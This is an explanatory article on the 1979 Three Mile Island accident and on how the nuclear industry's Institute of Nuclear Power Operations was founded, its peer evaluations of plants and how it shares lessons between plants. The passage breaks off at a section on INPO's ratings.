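# The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: peer evaluation of nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

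## What went wrong at Three Mile Island, and who was supposed to prevent it?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private American body that inspects nuclear power plants, grades them confidentially and presses the weakest to improve. The companies that run the plants pay for it, and they founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partially melted down. INPO cannot fine or close a plant; that power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. INPO has recently come up in debates about artificial intelligence as a possible template for the companies that train the most capable AI models.

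The accident explains most of what INPO later became. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), J. Samuel Walker, who was the NRC's historian, calls it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The equipment failure that began it was minor, and the plant had working systems to deal with it, but the operators turned those systems down because their training had taught them to.

### How a pressurised-water reactor stays cool

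A nuclear plant boils water to turn a turbine. A pressurised-water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, does this with two separate loops of water. The primary loop runs through the core, where uranium fuel rods heat the water to roughly 600°F (315°C). The plant keeps this water liquid by holding it at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. Pumps push it through the steam generators, large heat exchangers in which heat passes through the walls of thin metal tubes to the secondary loop without the water mixing. The secondary water boils, and the steam drives the turbine. A condenser then turns the steam back into water, and the feedwater pumps return it to the steam generators.

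If the feedwater stops, the steam generators soon can't carry heat away, and the reactor has to shut down. In an emergency shutdown, called a scram, control rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds. But radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of full power, or around 160 megawatts for a reactor the size of Three Mile Island's Unit 2, so the core must stay covered with water long after the scram.

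The pressurizer is a tall tank connected to the primary loop, partly filled with water and with a cushion of steam on top. Operators use the steam to control the pressure of the whole loop, and a relief valve at the top of the tank lets steam out if the pressure climbs too high. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the reactor vessel had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. Control-room operators looked at the water level in the pressurizer instead, and if it was high, they assumed that water covered the core.

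### The morning of 28 March 1979

The standard account of that morning is *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, chaired the twelve-member commission, which President Carter appointed. The report reconstructs the first minutes almost second by second.

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the main feedwater pumps of Unit 2 stopped. The NRC still leaves open whether the cause was mechanical or electrical. The turbine shut down, pressure in the primary loop rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor scrammed eight seconds after the pumps had stopped. The plant was designed to respond this way. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure dropped a few seconds later, but it stuck open.

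When a light on the control panel went out, the crew concluded that the valve had shut, but the light showed only whether the electrical signal holding the valve open was on, not the valve's position. Steam and water were pouring out of the primary loop in a loss-of-coolant accident, and nobody in the room knew it. The valve had been leaking for weeks, so the crew did not find a high temperature in its discharge pipe unusual. Over a hundred alarms went off in the early stages, and the crew had no way to silence the unimportant ones from the panel. Somebody had also left two valves shut on the emergency feedwater lines, so for eight minutes the backup pumps ran without getting any water to the steam generators. The Commission did not think this changed the outcome much, but it gave the crew another problem to worry about.

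Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen so low that high-pressure injection, the emergency system that forces cold water into the primary loop, started automatically. This was the right response to a leak, but within a few minutes the control-room operators had switched off one of the system's pumps and cut the flow from the other to a trickle.

The operators turned down the water because the pressurizer was about to fill. Their instructors had warned them never to let that happen, since without the tank's steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. But the level in the pressurizer was rising while the loop as a whole was losing water. As steam escaped and the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the loop began to boil, and the bubbles pushed water up into the tank. Given the instrument they trusted and the rule they knew, it's hard to see what else the operators would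 have done.

At 5:14 the crew turned off two of the main coolant pumps, which were shaking badly because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. They turned off the other two at 5:41. With nothing moving water through the core and very little being added, the water level in the vessel fell below the tops of the fuel rods. The rods' zirconium casings overheated and reacted with the steam, which released hydrogen, and the fuel began to melt. At 6:22, at the suggestion of a supervisor who had recently arrived, the crew closed the block valve, a second valve in the same line as the relief valve, ending a leak that had lasted two hours and 22 minutes. Engineers who examined the core years later found that about half of it had melted.

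The Commission concluded that the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the crew had left the emergency cooling on through the early stages.

Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average of 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, and that a person at the site boundary would have received less than 100, about the area's natural background dose for a year. An earlier edition of the NRC page records no deaths or injuries among workers or neighbours. The Commission considered mental distress the main effect on health. People had some reason for distress, since two days into the accident the governor had advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave.

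### The same accident, eighteen months earlier

On the evening of 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. In a later catalogue of accident precursors (events that could have led to severe core damage), the NRC traced the failure to a false signal in the system that guards against broken steam and feedwater pipes, and to a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. According to a timed technical account in the NRC's files, the missing relay caused the valve to receive nine open and close signals in 40 seconds, and it jammed after one of them. A control-room operator shut down the reactor by hand. Seventy seconds later, the pressure had dropped to 1,600 pounds per square inch and high-pressure injection came on.

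Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that night. His account, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, describes the same sequence that the Pennsylvania crew would later face: a loss of feedwater, a jump in pressure, an open valve and a steady loss of coolant. The Commission found that the Davis-Besse crew also saw the pressurizer level rising and wrongly interfered with the emergency injection. The plant was saved because it was running at only 9 per cent power, which left far less heat to remove, and because the crew worked out what was happening after about twenty minutes and closed the block valve.

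Davis-Besse is more damning evidence than the accident itself, because several people understood it at the time. Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo on 1 November 1977 suggesting that the company tell its customers. Jack Devanney, an engineer and blogger who is scathing about the affair, recounts in *A Little Background* that the training and procedures department brushed Kelly off, and that one of its staff wrote back that the Davis-Besse crew had done the right thing. The Commission's account supports the general picture. In February 1978 a more senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer, Bert Dunn, warned colleagues in writing that the same event at full power would quite possibly, and perhaps probably, have uncovered the core. The company was still debating his proposed instructions when Three Mile Island melted down.

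The NRC, like the manufacturer, had been warned. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, independently worked out why the pressurizer level could mislead a crew, and his analysis reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. An NRC official pointed out the same danger in January 1978. Neither organisation told any utility about it. The NRC did circulate a short notice of the Davis-Besse event, but under the heading "Valve malfunctions", next to an item about valves with a faulty relay and a leak. Readers would have learned from the heading that a valve had failed, but not the more useful fact that a trained crew had misread the failure and reduced the cooling.

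According to the Commission, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before March 1979, and the company had not told its customers or highlighted the problem in its training.

### Who was responsible for safety?

The operator was formally responsible for preventing the accident. In the nuclear industry, "operator" means the company that holds the licence to run a plant, which at Three Mile Island was Metropolitan Edison, a subsidiary of General Public Utilities. Dozens of utilities held such licences in 1979, some for several reactors and others for only one. They bought their reactors, and often training and technical advice, from four manufacturers: General Electric, Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox.

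The NRC oversaw them all. It had opened in January 1975 after Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC's main job was (and is) to license reactors, write the safety rules, inspect plants for compliance and punish violations, if necessary by ordering a plant to shut down. At the time of the accident, it had only just begun to station inspectors permanently at plants. The NRC dates the authority for resident inspectors to 1977 and lists the programme's expansion among the changes that followed the accident.

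Most of the rules were about equipment. Designers and regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, where safety depends on machines that react faster than people can. Small leaks, which give operators hours to make things better or worse, had received much less attention. The Commission found that this approach could leave valves without the NRC's strictest scrutiny, which was reserved for items classed as "safety-related". The relief valve and the block valve behind it were both excluded because each was treated as a backup for the other.

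Other investigators reached similar conclusions. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared eight inquiries into the accident. It reported in *Three Mile Island* (1980) that most of the investigators blamed a combination of equipment malfunctions, poor training, poor design and inadequate procedures. GAO added that the NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not thought most of them important, given its approach to licensing.

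### What the Kemeny Commission found and asked for

The Commission had expected to focus on hardware, but it concluded that the equipment was good enough and that the basic problems were "people-related".

Metropolitan Edison was legally responsible for training its operators but lacked the expertise to do it alone, so it hired Babcock & Wilcox for part of the work. Babcock & Wilcox was responsible only for its own part, and its instructors did not know exactly which procedures were in force at the plant. Trainees had never seen the simulator show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell. Candidates could fail the emergency procedures section of the NRC's licensing examination and still pass on their average mark. The training programme at Three Mile Island met the NRC's standards, yet it left operators unprepared for a stuck valve.

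The Commission was equally critical of management and attitudes. It thought that years of operation without a known injury to the public had turned a belief that the plants were safe enough into a conviction, and that people with such a conviction stop looking for trouble. It found that the NRC had no systematic way of searching reports from the plants for signs of danger. It also argued that a huge and complicated body of regulations can itself harm safety, because companies come to focus on satisfying the regulations and mistake that for safety. The Commission had studied only one operator and one manufacturer in depth, and it extended its criticism to the rest of the industry only to the extent that those companies were typical.

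The Commission advised the government to abolish the five-member NRC and put a single administrator in charge. Carter kept the five commissioners but strengthened the chairman's powers. The Commission's advice to the industry had a more lasting effect. Since compliance with federal rules did not guarantee safety, it wrote, the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". It called for standards for management, quality assurance and operating practice, and for independent evaluations of whether plants met them. It also wanted the industry to collect and analyse operating experience (reports of faults and near misses) from every plant and quickly send the lessons to whoever needed them, which had not happened after Davis-Besse. It named INPO, which the utilities were already setting up, as a body that might do this work.

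This kind of arrangement is called self-regulation, in which companies set their own rules and enforce them through a body they create and fund. INPO does this mainly through peer evaluations, in which a team that includes staff from other operators inspects a plant. The obvious objection is that such a body will go easy on its own members. One common reply is that it has a government backstop, a public authority (here the NRC) that can punish or shut down a company that ignores its peers. The other is that nuclear operators are mutual hostages, meaning that an accident at any one of them would seriously harm them all, so after Three Mile Island every utility with a reactor had its own reasons to care how the others ran theirs.

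## Why did the utilities create INPO, and how was it set up?

William S. Lee, the president of Duke Power in North Carolina, dated the idea to April and May 1979, a few weeks after the accident. He said that he and other utility executives had equated safety with compliance and had learned that they were wrong. Lee was speaking at a public meeting on 11 March 1980, where INPO's leaders explained to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) what they were building. INPO was then three months old and had 36 people. The NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980) is the transcript of that meeting. The founders had every reason to sound responsible in front of their regulator, but the commissioners asked awkward questions and got some frank answers.

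Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main scholarly history, presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation and attributes this to the pressure that a community of companies can put on its members. INPO keeps its evaluation reports confidential, so anyone writing its history depends heavily on what insiders are willing to tell. Most other accounts of the early years also call for caution, since INPO or its former leaders wrote many of them.

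### From the accident to the founding

A committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association that promoted the peaceful use of nuclear energy, recommended that the utilities set up an institute to deal with the problems of running plants, according to an industry account published by the National Academies. Lee and Jack Pfister, the general manager of the Salt River Project, a public utility in Arizona, then chaired a steering committee that worked on the idea. On 28 June 1979 the Forum announced the plan together with three associations representing investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities.

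Chauncey Starr, the vice chairman of the utilities' joint research institute, helped work out the details. That summer he met Roger Mattson, who was leading the NRC's study of the lessons of the accident. Mattson (1979) told the commissioners in *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives* that Starr wanted a staff of about 200 to evaluate plants, train utility executives, accredit training courses and help companies prepare for emergencies. Starr hoped to start by January 1980. But the organisers still had to convince some 250 chief executives that the new institute would be useful, and they were about to hold regional meetings to do so.

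All of this happened before the Kemeny Commission reported at the end of October, so INPO cannot simply have been a response to the Commission's recommendations, as it is described in *Our history*, a page from its international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says only that the Commission helped influence the industry's decision. That fits the dates better, since the executives knew all summer that a presidential inquiry was examining them. The Commission's endorsement also made it harder for the utilities to back out. On 7 December President Carter called on the industry to set safety standards and monitor compliance with them, and the utilities formally established INPO the same month. It started work in temporary offices north of Atlanta.

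### What the utilities were afraid of

Lee told the commissioners that the utilities now clearly understood their "interdependence one with the other" on safety. He said they also depended on each other for nuclear power's place in the country's energy supply. Wallace (2011), drawing on his time as a utility executive, gives a similar explanation in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, listing the loss of public trust and a fear of the unknown alongside safety.

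The utilities were also setting up a mutual insurer, the future NEIL, whose members might have to pay an extra premium after another member's accident. One of the INPO delegation said that a member in that position would want to be sure his colleagues were as good as he was. The founders had originally planned to make INPO membership a condition of the insurance, but they postponed the idea after their lawyers warned them about antitrust law.

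The utilities also wanted less regulation, or at least less new regulation. Lee's model was the code for boilers and pressure vessels, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes and the NRC accepts as meeting its requirements. He suggested that if INPO did its job well, the NRC might one day treat INPO's standards the same way and only audit them. John Ahearne, the NRC's chairman, replied that unless Congress changed the law, his staff had to do the work themselves until the NRC formally concluded that something else met the legal requirements.

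Lee closed the meeting by complaining about the "overwhelming regulatory morass" since the accident. By one estimate, a single plan under consideration would take 13,000 man-years to carry out, and Lee feared that paperwork was taking up the time of the people who were supposed to keep the plants safe. He admitted that he had no hard data. His concern was fair, and the Kemeny Commission had made a similar criticism, but any regulated company would be expected to say the same. NRC commissioner Peter Bradford warned the delegation that self-regulating industry groups sometimes end up protecting the lowest common denominator.

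It's hard to say which of these fears mattered most, and the founders probably didn't need to decide. Another accident would bring heavier regulation, so even an executive who cared only about keeping the government out had a reason to want other utilities' reactors run properly.

### Who joined, who paid and who was in charge

The founders based INPO's membership on the companies that held reactor licences. John Selby, the chairman of Consumers Power in Michigan and an INPO director, explained that the licensee was ultimately responsible for the safety of its plant and that INPO was there to help. Companies that only owned a share of a reactor could join too, but the licensee had to collect the money. Utilities that had started building a reactor were also eligible, because by then they had begun to think about training the people who would run it.

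Members paid for INPO through dues, under a formula that Lee described to the commissioners. Each company got one point for joining, one for each site and half a point for each reactor. INPO divided its 1980 budget of $11 million by the industry's total points, which came to about $39,000 a point. A company with a single reactor owed two and a half points, or $97,500. One with six reactors at three sites owed seven points, or $273,000, which was less than half as much per reactor. A reactor's output didn't affect the dues unless it was very small, which makes some sense, since the work of inspecting a plant doesn't depend much on its output. By the day of the meeting, 54 of about 64 eligible companies had paid and none had refused.

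The board's members came from the utilities, mostly from top management. Of the eleven directors whose biographies INPO gave the commissioners, only two, Carl Andognini of Boston Edison and Glenn Reed of Wisconsin Electric, ran nuclear operations. Two others had joined their companies in the late 1940s, before any American utility had a reactor. For executives like these, nuclear power was a late addition to a business built on other fuels. INPO planned to hold its first workshop for chief executives that May. Putting such executives on the board got them personally involved, and they could approve more spending or replace the people in charge, which a plant manager often could not do.

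INPO still considers the engagement of chief executives fundamental. In its chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, it puts this first among six characteristics that make its model work. The bylaws now also require at least two directors with recent experience directly supervising a nuclear plant.

The people INPO inspects also set its budget and choose its president. To partly offset this drawback, the founders created an advisory council of outsiders. Its first members included Patrick Haggerty, a former chairman of Texas Instruments, and Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering, both of whom had sat on the Kemeny Commission. They also included a former director of safety at NASA, a biochemist from Harlem Hospital and a board member of several Texas environmental organisations. INPO was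 about to add somebody from the association of state utility commissioners, whose members would decide whether companies could recover the cost of safety improvements from their customers. The council planned to meet every quarter, and INPO promised to report the council's work to the directors. However, the council could only advise, and none of its members sat on the board.

### The admiral and his inspectors

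The founders considered 107 candidates for president and chose Eugene "Dennis" Wilkinson, a 61-year-old retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Remembering the 100th Birthday of Vice Admiral Wilkinson*, he had not sought the job and had to be persuaded.

The navy had been running reactors since the 1950s under Admiral Hyman Rickover, who was famous for his strictness about training and accountability. Rickover's group had inspected the reactors from the beginning, and Wilkinson had helped set up formal inspection teams in about 1966. He told the commissioners that people joined such a team for perhaps three years, and that by their nineteenth inspection they had become a lot better at it.

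Wilkinson wanted to reproduce this at INPO with a mix of permanent inspectors and experienced staff on loan from the utilities. The borrowed employees would stay for a year or two, see good and bad practice at many plants, and take what they learned back to their utilities. He expected all of INPO's technical staff, himself included, to go out to the plants and get "their fingernails dirty". He also intended to report inspection results directly to each utility's top management, who had the power to fix problems.

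Wilkinson's ideas about standards also came from the navy. Nobody achieves 100 per cent, he said, but if your standard is 90 per cent, you won't get 90 either. INPO would therefore measure plants against the best performance it could find anywhere in the industry, instead of writing minimum requirements. Wilkinson thought this could help even good plants. After his first ten site visits, he believed that companies heard about each other's equipment faults, such as steam generator problems, but might never hear about a good idea for running a plant, such as a clever way to organise maintenance.

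Zack Pate, who had commanded nuclear submarines and worked directly for Rickover, joined Wilkinson in 1980 and succeeded him four years later. In a letter about Rickover's legacy, Pate (2015) recalled that by about 1990 INPO had around 400 employees, of whom 65 had served in the navy's nuclear programme. More than 20 of those 65 had commanded a nuclear submarine or cruiser, and nine of INPO's eleven most senior executives were navy nuclear veterans. Many other veterans of the programme had joined the utilities. At some plants more than half of the control-room operators came from the navy, and several former officers became chief executives.

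Pate wrote his letter to make sure that Rickover got credit, so it would be wise to discount it a little, though he concedes that some people had resented Rickover's approach and that many who were never in the navy contributed to the industry's improvement. Going by his staffing figures, an INPO inspector in 1990 would often have been talking to somebody with the same training, which must have made it easier to agree on what a well-run control room looked like. But Pate remembers former navy men praising their old training to him even when they were unhappy about INPO's latest inspection.

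### Learning to evaluate a plant

INPO's first evaluations were not very good. By March 1980 it had done one, and a team was due to start the second the following week at Farley, a plant in Alabama. Wilkinson called them "pilot" evaluations and said that the early teams would not be very qualified. INPO had formed only two teams, and most of the members were on loan. It also hadn't finished setting the benchmarks for judging plants, because it planned to develop them from the inspections.

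Wilkinson also didn't know whether INPO would grade plants or only list what they needed to fix, and he expected the utilities to have mixed feelings about grades. He said the written results would be part of the public record. Lee corrected him, saying that each utility would decide for itself whether to publish, though every one he had spoken to intended to. INPO later decided to give grades, and it keeps both the grade and the report confidential.

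Wilkinson spent his four years in charge turning the pilots into a regular system. The National Academies' memorial tribute, *Eugene P. Wilkinson*, credits him with overseeing the creation of INPO's inspection criteria and protocols. The plants took longer to improve. According to INPO, a typical American plant in the early 1980s produced only 63 per cent of the electricity it could have generated at full power and had six automatic scrams a year. Pate considered the industry's performance then among the worst in the world and often heard foreign colleagues deride it at conferences.

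By the mid-1980s, INPO had better connections as well as better methods. Quite a few of Rickover's former staff had moved to the NRC, and two of his retired admirals, Lando Zech and Kenneth Carr, went on to chair it in succession. Pate says both supported INPO and helped build its credibility. Senior executives from about 14 countries were following INPO's work through an advisory committee, and by Pate's account they were impressed even before the 1986 Chernobyl accident gave them a reason to copy INPO.

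INPO now has 22 members, down from 27 in 2007, including every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Its budget is about $110 million, which is ten times its 1980 budget, or somewhat more than double after adjusting for inflation. Most of the money still comes from dues based on each member's number of sites and reactors. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, and staff on loan bring the total to roughly 375. The industry also expected to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, many of them on teams that evaluate other companies' plants.

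## What happens in an INPO peer evaluation?

An American nuclear plant now hosts an INPO evaluation about every two years. INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 national report describes two alternating kinds. The larger is a peer review by a team of roughly 18 to 25 people, which also counts as a review for WANO, INPO's international counterpart. The other is a "continuum site visit" two years later, for which INPO may send as few as four people if the plant is doing well.

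INPO doesn't publish its evaluations, but it sometimes lets the NRC send an observer. *Observation of INPO Evaluation Process at Point Beach Nuclear Plant* (Polich, 1991) is an NRC observer's memo to his managers about two weeks he spent with a team in Wisconsin in September 1990. It is much more specific than INPO's current description of its methods, but the two agree on most of the steps, so the memo is still a good guide to how an evaluation works.

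### The standard

INPO judges plants against its *Performance Objectives and Criteria*, which it writes with its members and, in the latest edition, with WANO. Each objective describes a good result in one area of a plant's work, and its criteria describe what a team would expect to find at a plant that achieves it. The current edition covers 15 areas. Some, such as maintenance and chemistry, belong to one department, while others, such as equipment reliability, depend on several departments working together.

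According to Polich, satisfying every criterion was neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting an objective, so the evaluators had to decide whether a plant had met it. This reliance on judgment suits a body founded by utilities that had confused compliance with safety, but it also makes findings harder to predict or argue with. In 1990 INPO didn't even show the utilities its detailed instructions on what evaluators should look for in each area.

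### Before the visit

The Point Beach evaluation began with a one-day visit by the team manager, who toured the plant, met its managers and asked for documents. INPO's staff in Atlanta compiled a report with the plant's operating statistics, the results of its last evaluation and its progress since then. The evaluators also reviewed equipment failure data, procedures and completed work requests.

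They then wrote a plan for each of eight areas. The plans varied by plant and usually covered whatever the previous team had criticised, but every team checked whether the plant had acted on INPO's warnings about events at other plants.

Teams now start with much more data, because plants send INPO operating figures every month. Some evaluators also visit early to watch the plant during a refuelling outage or another busy period.

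### Two weeks on site

The Point Beach team had 22 evaluators and managers, 18 of whom stayed for both weeks. They were INPO staff, trainees and peers from other utilities. Teams were still about that size three decades later. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, reported that 20 evaluators had spent two weeks at Nine Mile Point in New York, following jobs in all the site's work groups.

At Point Beach, the evaluators first walked through the entire plant, including the high-radiation areas. When they saw a fault, they wrote it on a blue index card with its location and the number of any tag the plant had already hung on it, and passed the card to whichever colleague covered that area. Later, in what INPO called a "challenge", the maintenance evaluators picked between 25 and 75 cards and gave the plant a few days to find out whether it had known about each fault and when it expected to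 fix it. The team could judge from the answers how well the plant tracked its defects.

The evaluators spent much of their time watching people work. Each day they chose the most significant jobs and, when they could, followed them from start to finish. They also interviewed mechanics, control-room operators, engineers, supervisors and managers. INPO considers simulator exercises a key part of every evaluation and uses them to watch how crews handle abnormal and emergency conditions. Teams also try to observe reactor startups, shutdowns and emergency drills. The team leader examines how the plant's managers lead and work together.

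The team met every evening to compare notes. Each lead evaluator also met daily with a counterpart at the plant. The evaluators kept their remarks to these counterparts general early in the visit and made them more specific as examples accumulated. Some counterparts got defensive. The evaluators always presented a concern as the team's, so that nobody could dismiss it as one person's opinion.

Polich saw maintenance workers break industrial safety rules and depart from their procedures in front of evaluators, and he was struck that the evaluators didn't tell the plant for a day or two. They would have spoken up at once about an imminent danger, but otherwise they could wait to find out whether a lapse was isolated or typical of the plant. An NRC inspector would have raised it immediately. Waiting lets a bad habit continue a little longer, but a plant that hears about a lapse right away may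 be more careful than usual for the rest of the evaluation.

### From observations to findings

INPO did not let its evaluators pass judgement in the field. They recorded facts and avoided the words "finding" and "good practice" in front of the plant's staff. On the last day, they discussed their concerns with the plant manager and left a draft of all their written observations. Back in Atlanta, other qualified evaluators and the department managers reviewed the proposed findings and could drop some or add new ones.

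INPO calls a finding an "area for improvement", or an "area of concern" if it comes from a smaller site visit. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, says that INPO writes one when it sees a sufficient gap in performance, and documents both the gap and its causes. INPO calls practices that other plants could copy "strengths".

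Polich thought that the field notes at Point Beach were very accurate but did not always show how serious a fact was. In WANO reviews, which were modelled on INPO's, the team addresses this problem by challenging every observation with the question "so what?" (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003, *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*). The team leader then tones down any blunt wording, which could again obscure how serious an observation is.

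About two weeks after leaving Point Beach, the team manager was due to return with a senior INPO executive for the exit meeting, where the utility's top managers could comment on the findings and correct mistakes. INPO now presents the results to the utility's chief executive. It also shares some of the team's subjective impressions, which it admits are often intuitive, hoping the utility will deal with problems before they affect the plant's performance. A regulator would find it hard to act on such impressions, and a company would have little reason to welcome them from an official who could fine it.

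The exit meeting at Nine Mile Point covered five strengths and two areas for improvement, and Bradshaw expected the final report about a month later. INPO also gives each plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5.

The utility has to reply to each finding in writing. In 1990 INPO's managers issued the final report only after they had accepted the replies. The utility sent a progress letter six months after that and another six weeks before the next evaluation. INPO still expects its members to deal with every area for improvement and checks that they have.

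### An illustration: the drain hose

Utilities Service Alliance's *After focus on t-mods, success for USA plants* (2019) suggests how small the evidence for a finding can be. INPO had criticised several of the Alliance's plants over unauthorised temporary modifications, which are changes workers make to equipment without proper approval. The examples include an air-conditioning unit with the wrong fasteners, a pipe without its heat-resistant insulation and a stray hose running to a floor drain. Engineers should assess such changes before they are made, since a hose that keeps the floor dry may also hide a worsening leak.

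INPO's reports on those plants are confidential, so the following case is an illustration. The faults are real, but the plant and the rest of the story are invented.

On the first day, an evaluator finds the untagged hose and fills in a card. Two colleagues find the fasteners and the bare pipe. None of these faults is an emergency, and the plant could fix all three in an afternoon, but when the team asks about them, the maintenance department has no record of any.

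The evaluators spend the next few days watching maintenance jobs. They see a mechanic attach another hose. He says everybody does this because an engineering review takes three weeks. His supervisor rarely leaves the office. Another supervisor has walked past the first hose many times and thought it was part of the plant.

The area for improvement therefore concerns management. It states that workers alter equipment without an engineering review, and attributes this to a slow approval process and supervisors who don't correct the practice. On the second cause, INPO had a written standard in *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004, replaced in 2012), which expected managers and supervisors to spend time in the field and correct deviations promptly.

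INPO would expect the plant to do more than remove the hoses. The plant would also need to search for other unauthorised changes, speed up the review of simple changes and get its supervisors out of their offices. If it had done all this, the next team would find few new hoses, and mechanics could explain how to get one approved. If the engineers were slow because head office had cut their numbers, INPO could pursue that too. It evaluates each utility's corporate office every six years, with a follow-up about halfway through, and Place says that the NRC doesn't typically look at corporate performance.

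### What visiting peers notice, and what they don't

NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal standards in specific areas, while a peer can object to something that breaks no rule. Wahlström and his co-authors argue that peers judge by an unstated norm, because they do similar work at their own plants and may have tried the same solutions. They understand why a job is difficult, and the people they observe can talk to them as colleagues.

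This could have helped at Three Mile Island, where an operator from another plant might well have asked why the relief valve's discharge pipe was hot. But the same visitor would probably have approved of the mistake that melted the core, because a peer who had learned the same rule about the pressurizer would have seen a crew following its training.

INPO's visiting peers come from utilities, and WANO has recruited only from nuclear plants. This shared background helps the hosts trust the team. Wahlström and colleagues suggest occasionally adding safety managers from airlines, chemical plants, offshore operations or health care. An outsider would miss many technical details but would be more likely to ask about something that everyone in the industry takes for granted.

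Polich found no procedure for making sure that INPO's evaluators covered every performance objective, either in one evaluation or over several. The evaluators assumed that problems would show up in the work they watched. The NRC's maintenance inspections followed a tree of required elements, and if inspectors skipped one, they had to decide whether to come back for it. INPO's method is better at catching everyday habits that no rule covers, but it is more likely than the NRC's to miss a weakness in something a plant seldom does, such as a procedure that nobody uses during those two weeks.

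Even an accurate finding may not change much. WANO's reviewers kept making the same observations, and Wahlström and his colleagues offer several possible reasons. Findings may be too abstract to connect with daily work, they may reflect dilemmas with no good solution, or the plant may be too busy. They also worry that plants could eventually learn the usual questions so well that the answers no longer reveal anything.

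### Accrediting the training

Poor training had left the crew at Three Mile Island unprepared for the accident, and INPO examines training separately from the rest of a plant's work. Its teams evaluate each plant's training programmes against objectives INPO developed with the industry. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board then decides whether to award or renew a programme's accreditation, put the programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Each programme must renew its accreditation every six years.

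According to Place, the board draws on a pool of 16 to 24 people from the nuclear industry, universities and industrial training in other fields, along with some NRC nominees. Five of them hear each case, and three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities. This gives outsiders a majority, which they have never had on INPO's own board of directors. Utilities have a strong reason to take the accreditation decisions seriously, because the NRC accepts accreditation as a way of meeting its training rule.

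### Learning from other plants

INPO's system for sharing operating experience is meant to prevent a repeat of 1977, when the main lesson of the incident at Davis-Besse never reached the other utilities. When something goes wrong at a plant, the operator enters a report in a shared database. The most urgent reports are due within six business days, and routine ones within 90 days. INPO screens the reports for significance and looks for trends, and it has begun to use AI to tag them by subject.

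If an event matters to other plants, INPO issues a report at one of four levels. Level 1 and 2 reports contain recommendations that every member has to act on, and evaluators check during their visits whether the actions worked. Level 3 reports describe an important event and its lessons, and Level 4 reports analyse trends, but neither contains recommendations.

INPO's work on damaged fuel rods followed this process. In 2017 and 2018 it sent teams of one INPO specialist and two industry peers to plants that had recently had fuel failures. It published an analysis of the causes in mid-2018, and in 2019 it issued a Level 2 report that made eliminating failures caused by debris a new industry standard.

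INPO has made it much easier to pass on a warning, but someone still has to recognise which part of an event matters. At Davis-Besse, the important part was the crew's misreading of the pressurizer, not the faulty valve.

### Watching plants between visits

In 1990 INPO relied on the two progress letters and some informal contact to follow a plant between evaluations. Since 2014 it has monitored plants continuously. Each monitor is an INPO employee who follows about six plants, reviewing their data and talking to the executives in charge of each site. Twice a quarter, all the monitors review the plants together, and each American plant gets a written summary of INPO's assessment. If a plant's performance starts to decline, its monitor works out a plan with the managers. If the decline is steep, INPO can assign the plant to a separate recovery group, which spends more time watching work on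 site.

INPO sorts plants by their current performance and how likely they are to sustain it. The best are in "Monitoring", where contact is routine. Those with some gaps are in "Augmented Monitoring", and those that pose a higher risk to the industry are in "Full Monitoring", which includes a "Special Focus" group for particular cases. Gallier reports that just under 70 per cent of the stations INPO oversees, some of them abroad, are in "Monitoring". INPO wants to raise that to 90 per cent by 2030. Since INPO also decides which plants go in each category, the percentage alone will not be very convincing evidence of improvement.

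The visits have also become more flexible. Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a trial in which a full team spent a week at the Minnesota plant and a week writing in Atlanta, and a smaller group then returned to check the findings. INPO introduced the continuum site visit in 2021, partly to reduce the burden on plants that consistently did well. INPO adjusts the team to the plant's performance, and the basic team of four includes only one industry peer.

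That is a big change from Point Beach, where 18 people stayed for two weeks. Sending more evaluators to the plants that need them makes sense if INPO knows which plants those are. Monthly data can show that a pump keeps failing, but they are less likely to show that mechanics have stopped asking engineers for approval. In its 2004 principles, INPO warned against focusing on a narrow set of performance indicators. If a plant's figures are good while its staff's habits are getting worse, a large team may not return until the next full peer review, up to four years after the last one.

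## How does INPO put pressure on a poorly run plant?

INPO can't fine a utility or revoke its licence, so it relies on people who have influence over the utility. It reports a bad evaluation to the utility's chief executive first. If the plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the problem to other chief executives, the utility's board of directors and the NRC. The utility's insurer also reads the evaluation results.

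### The rating

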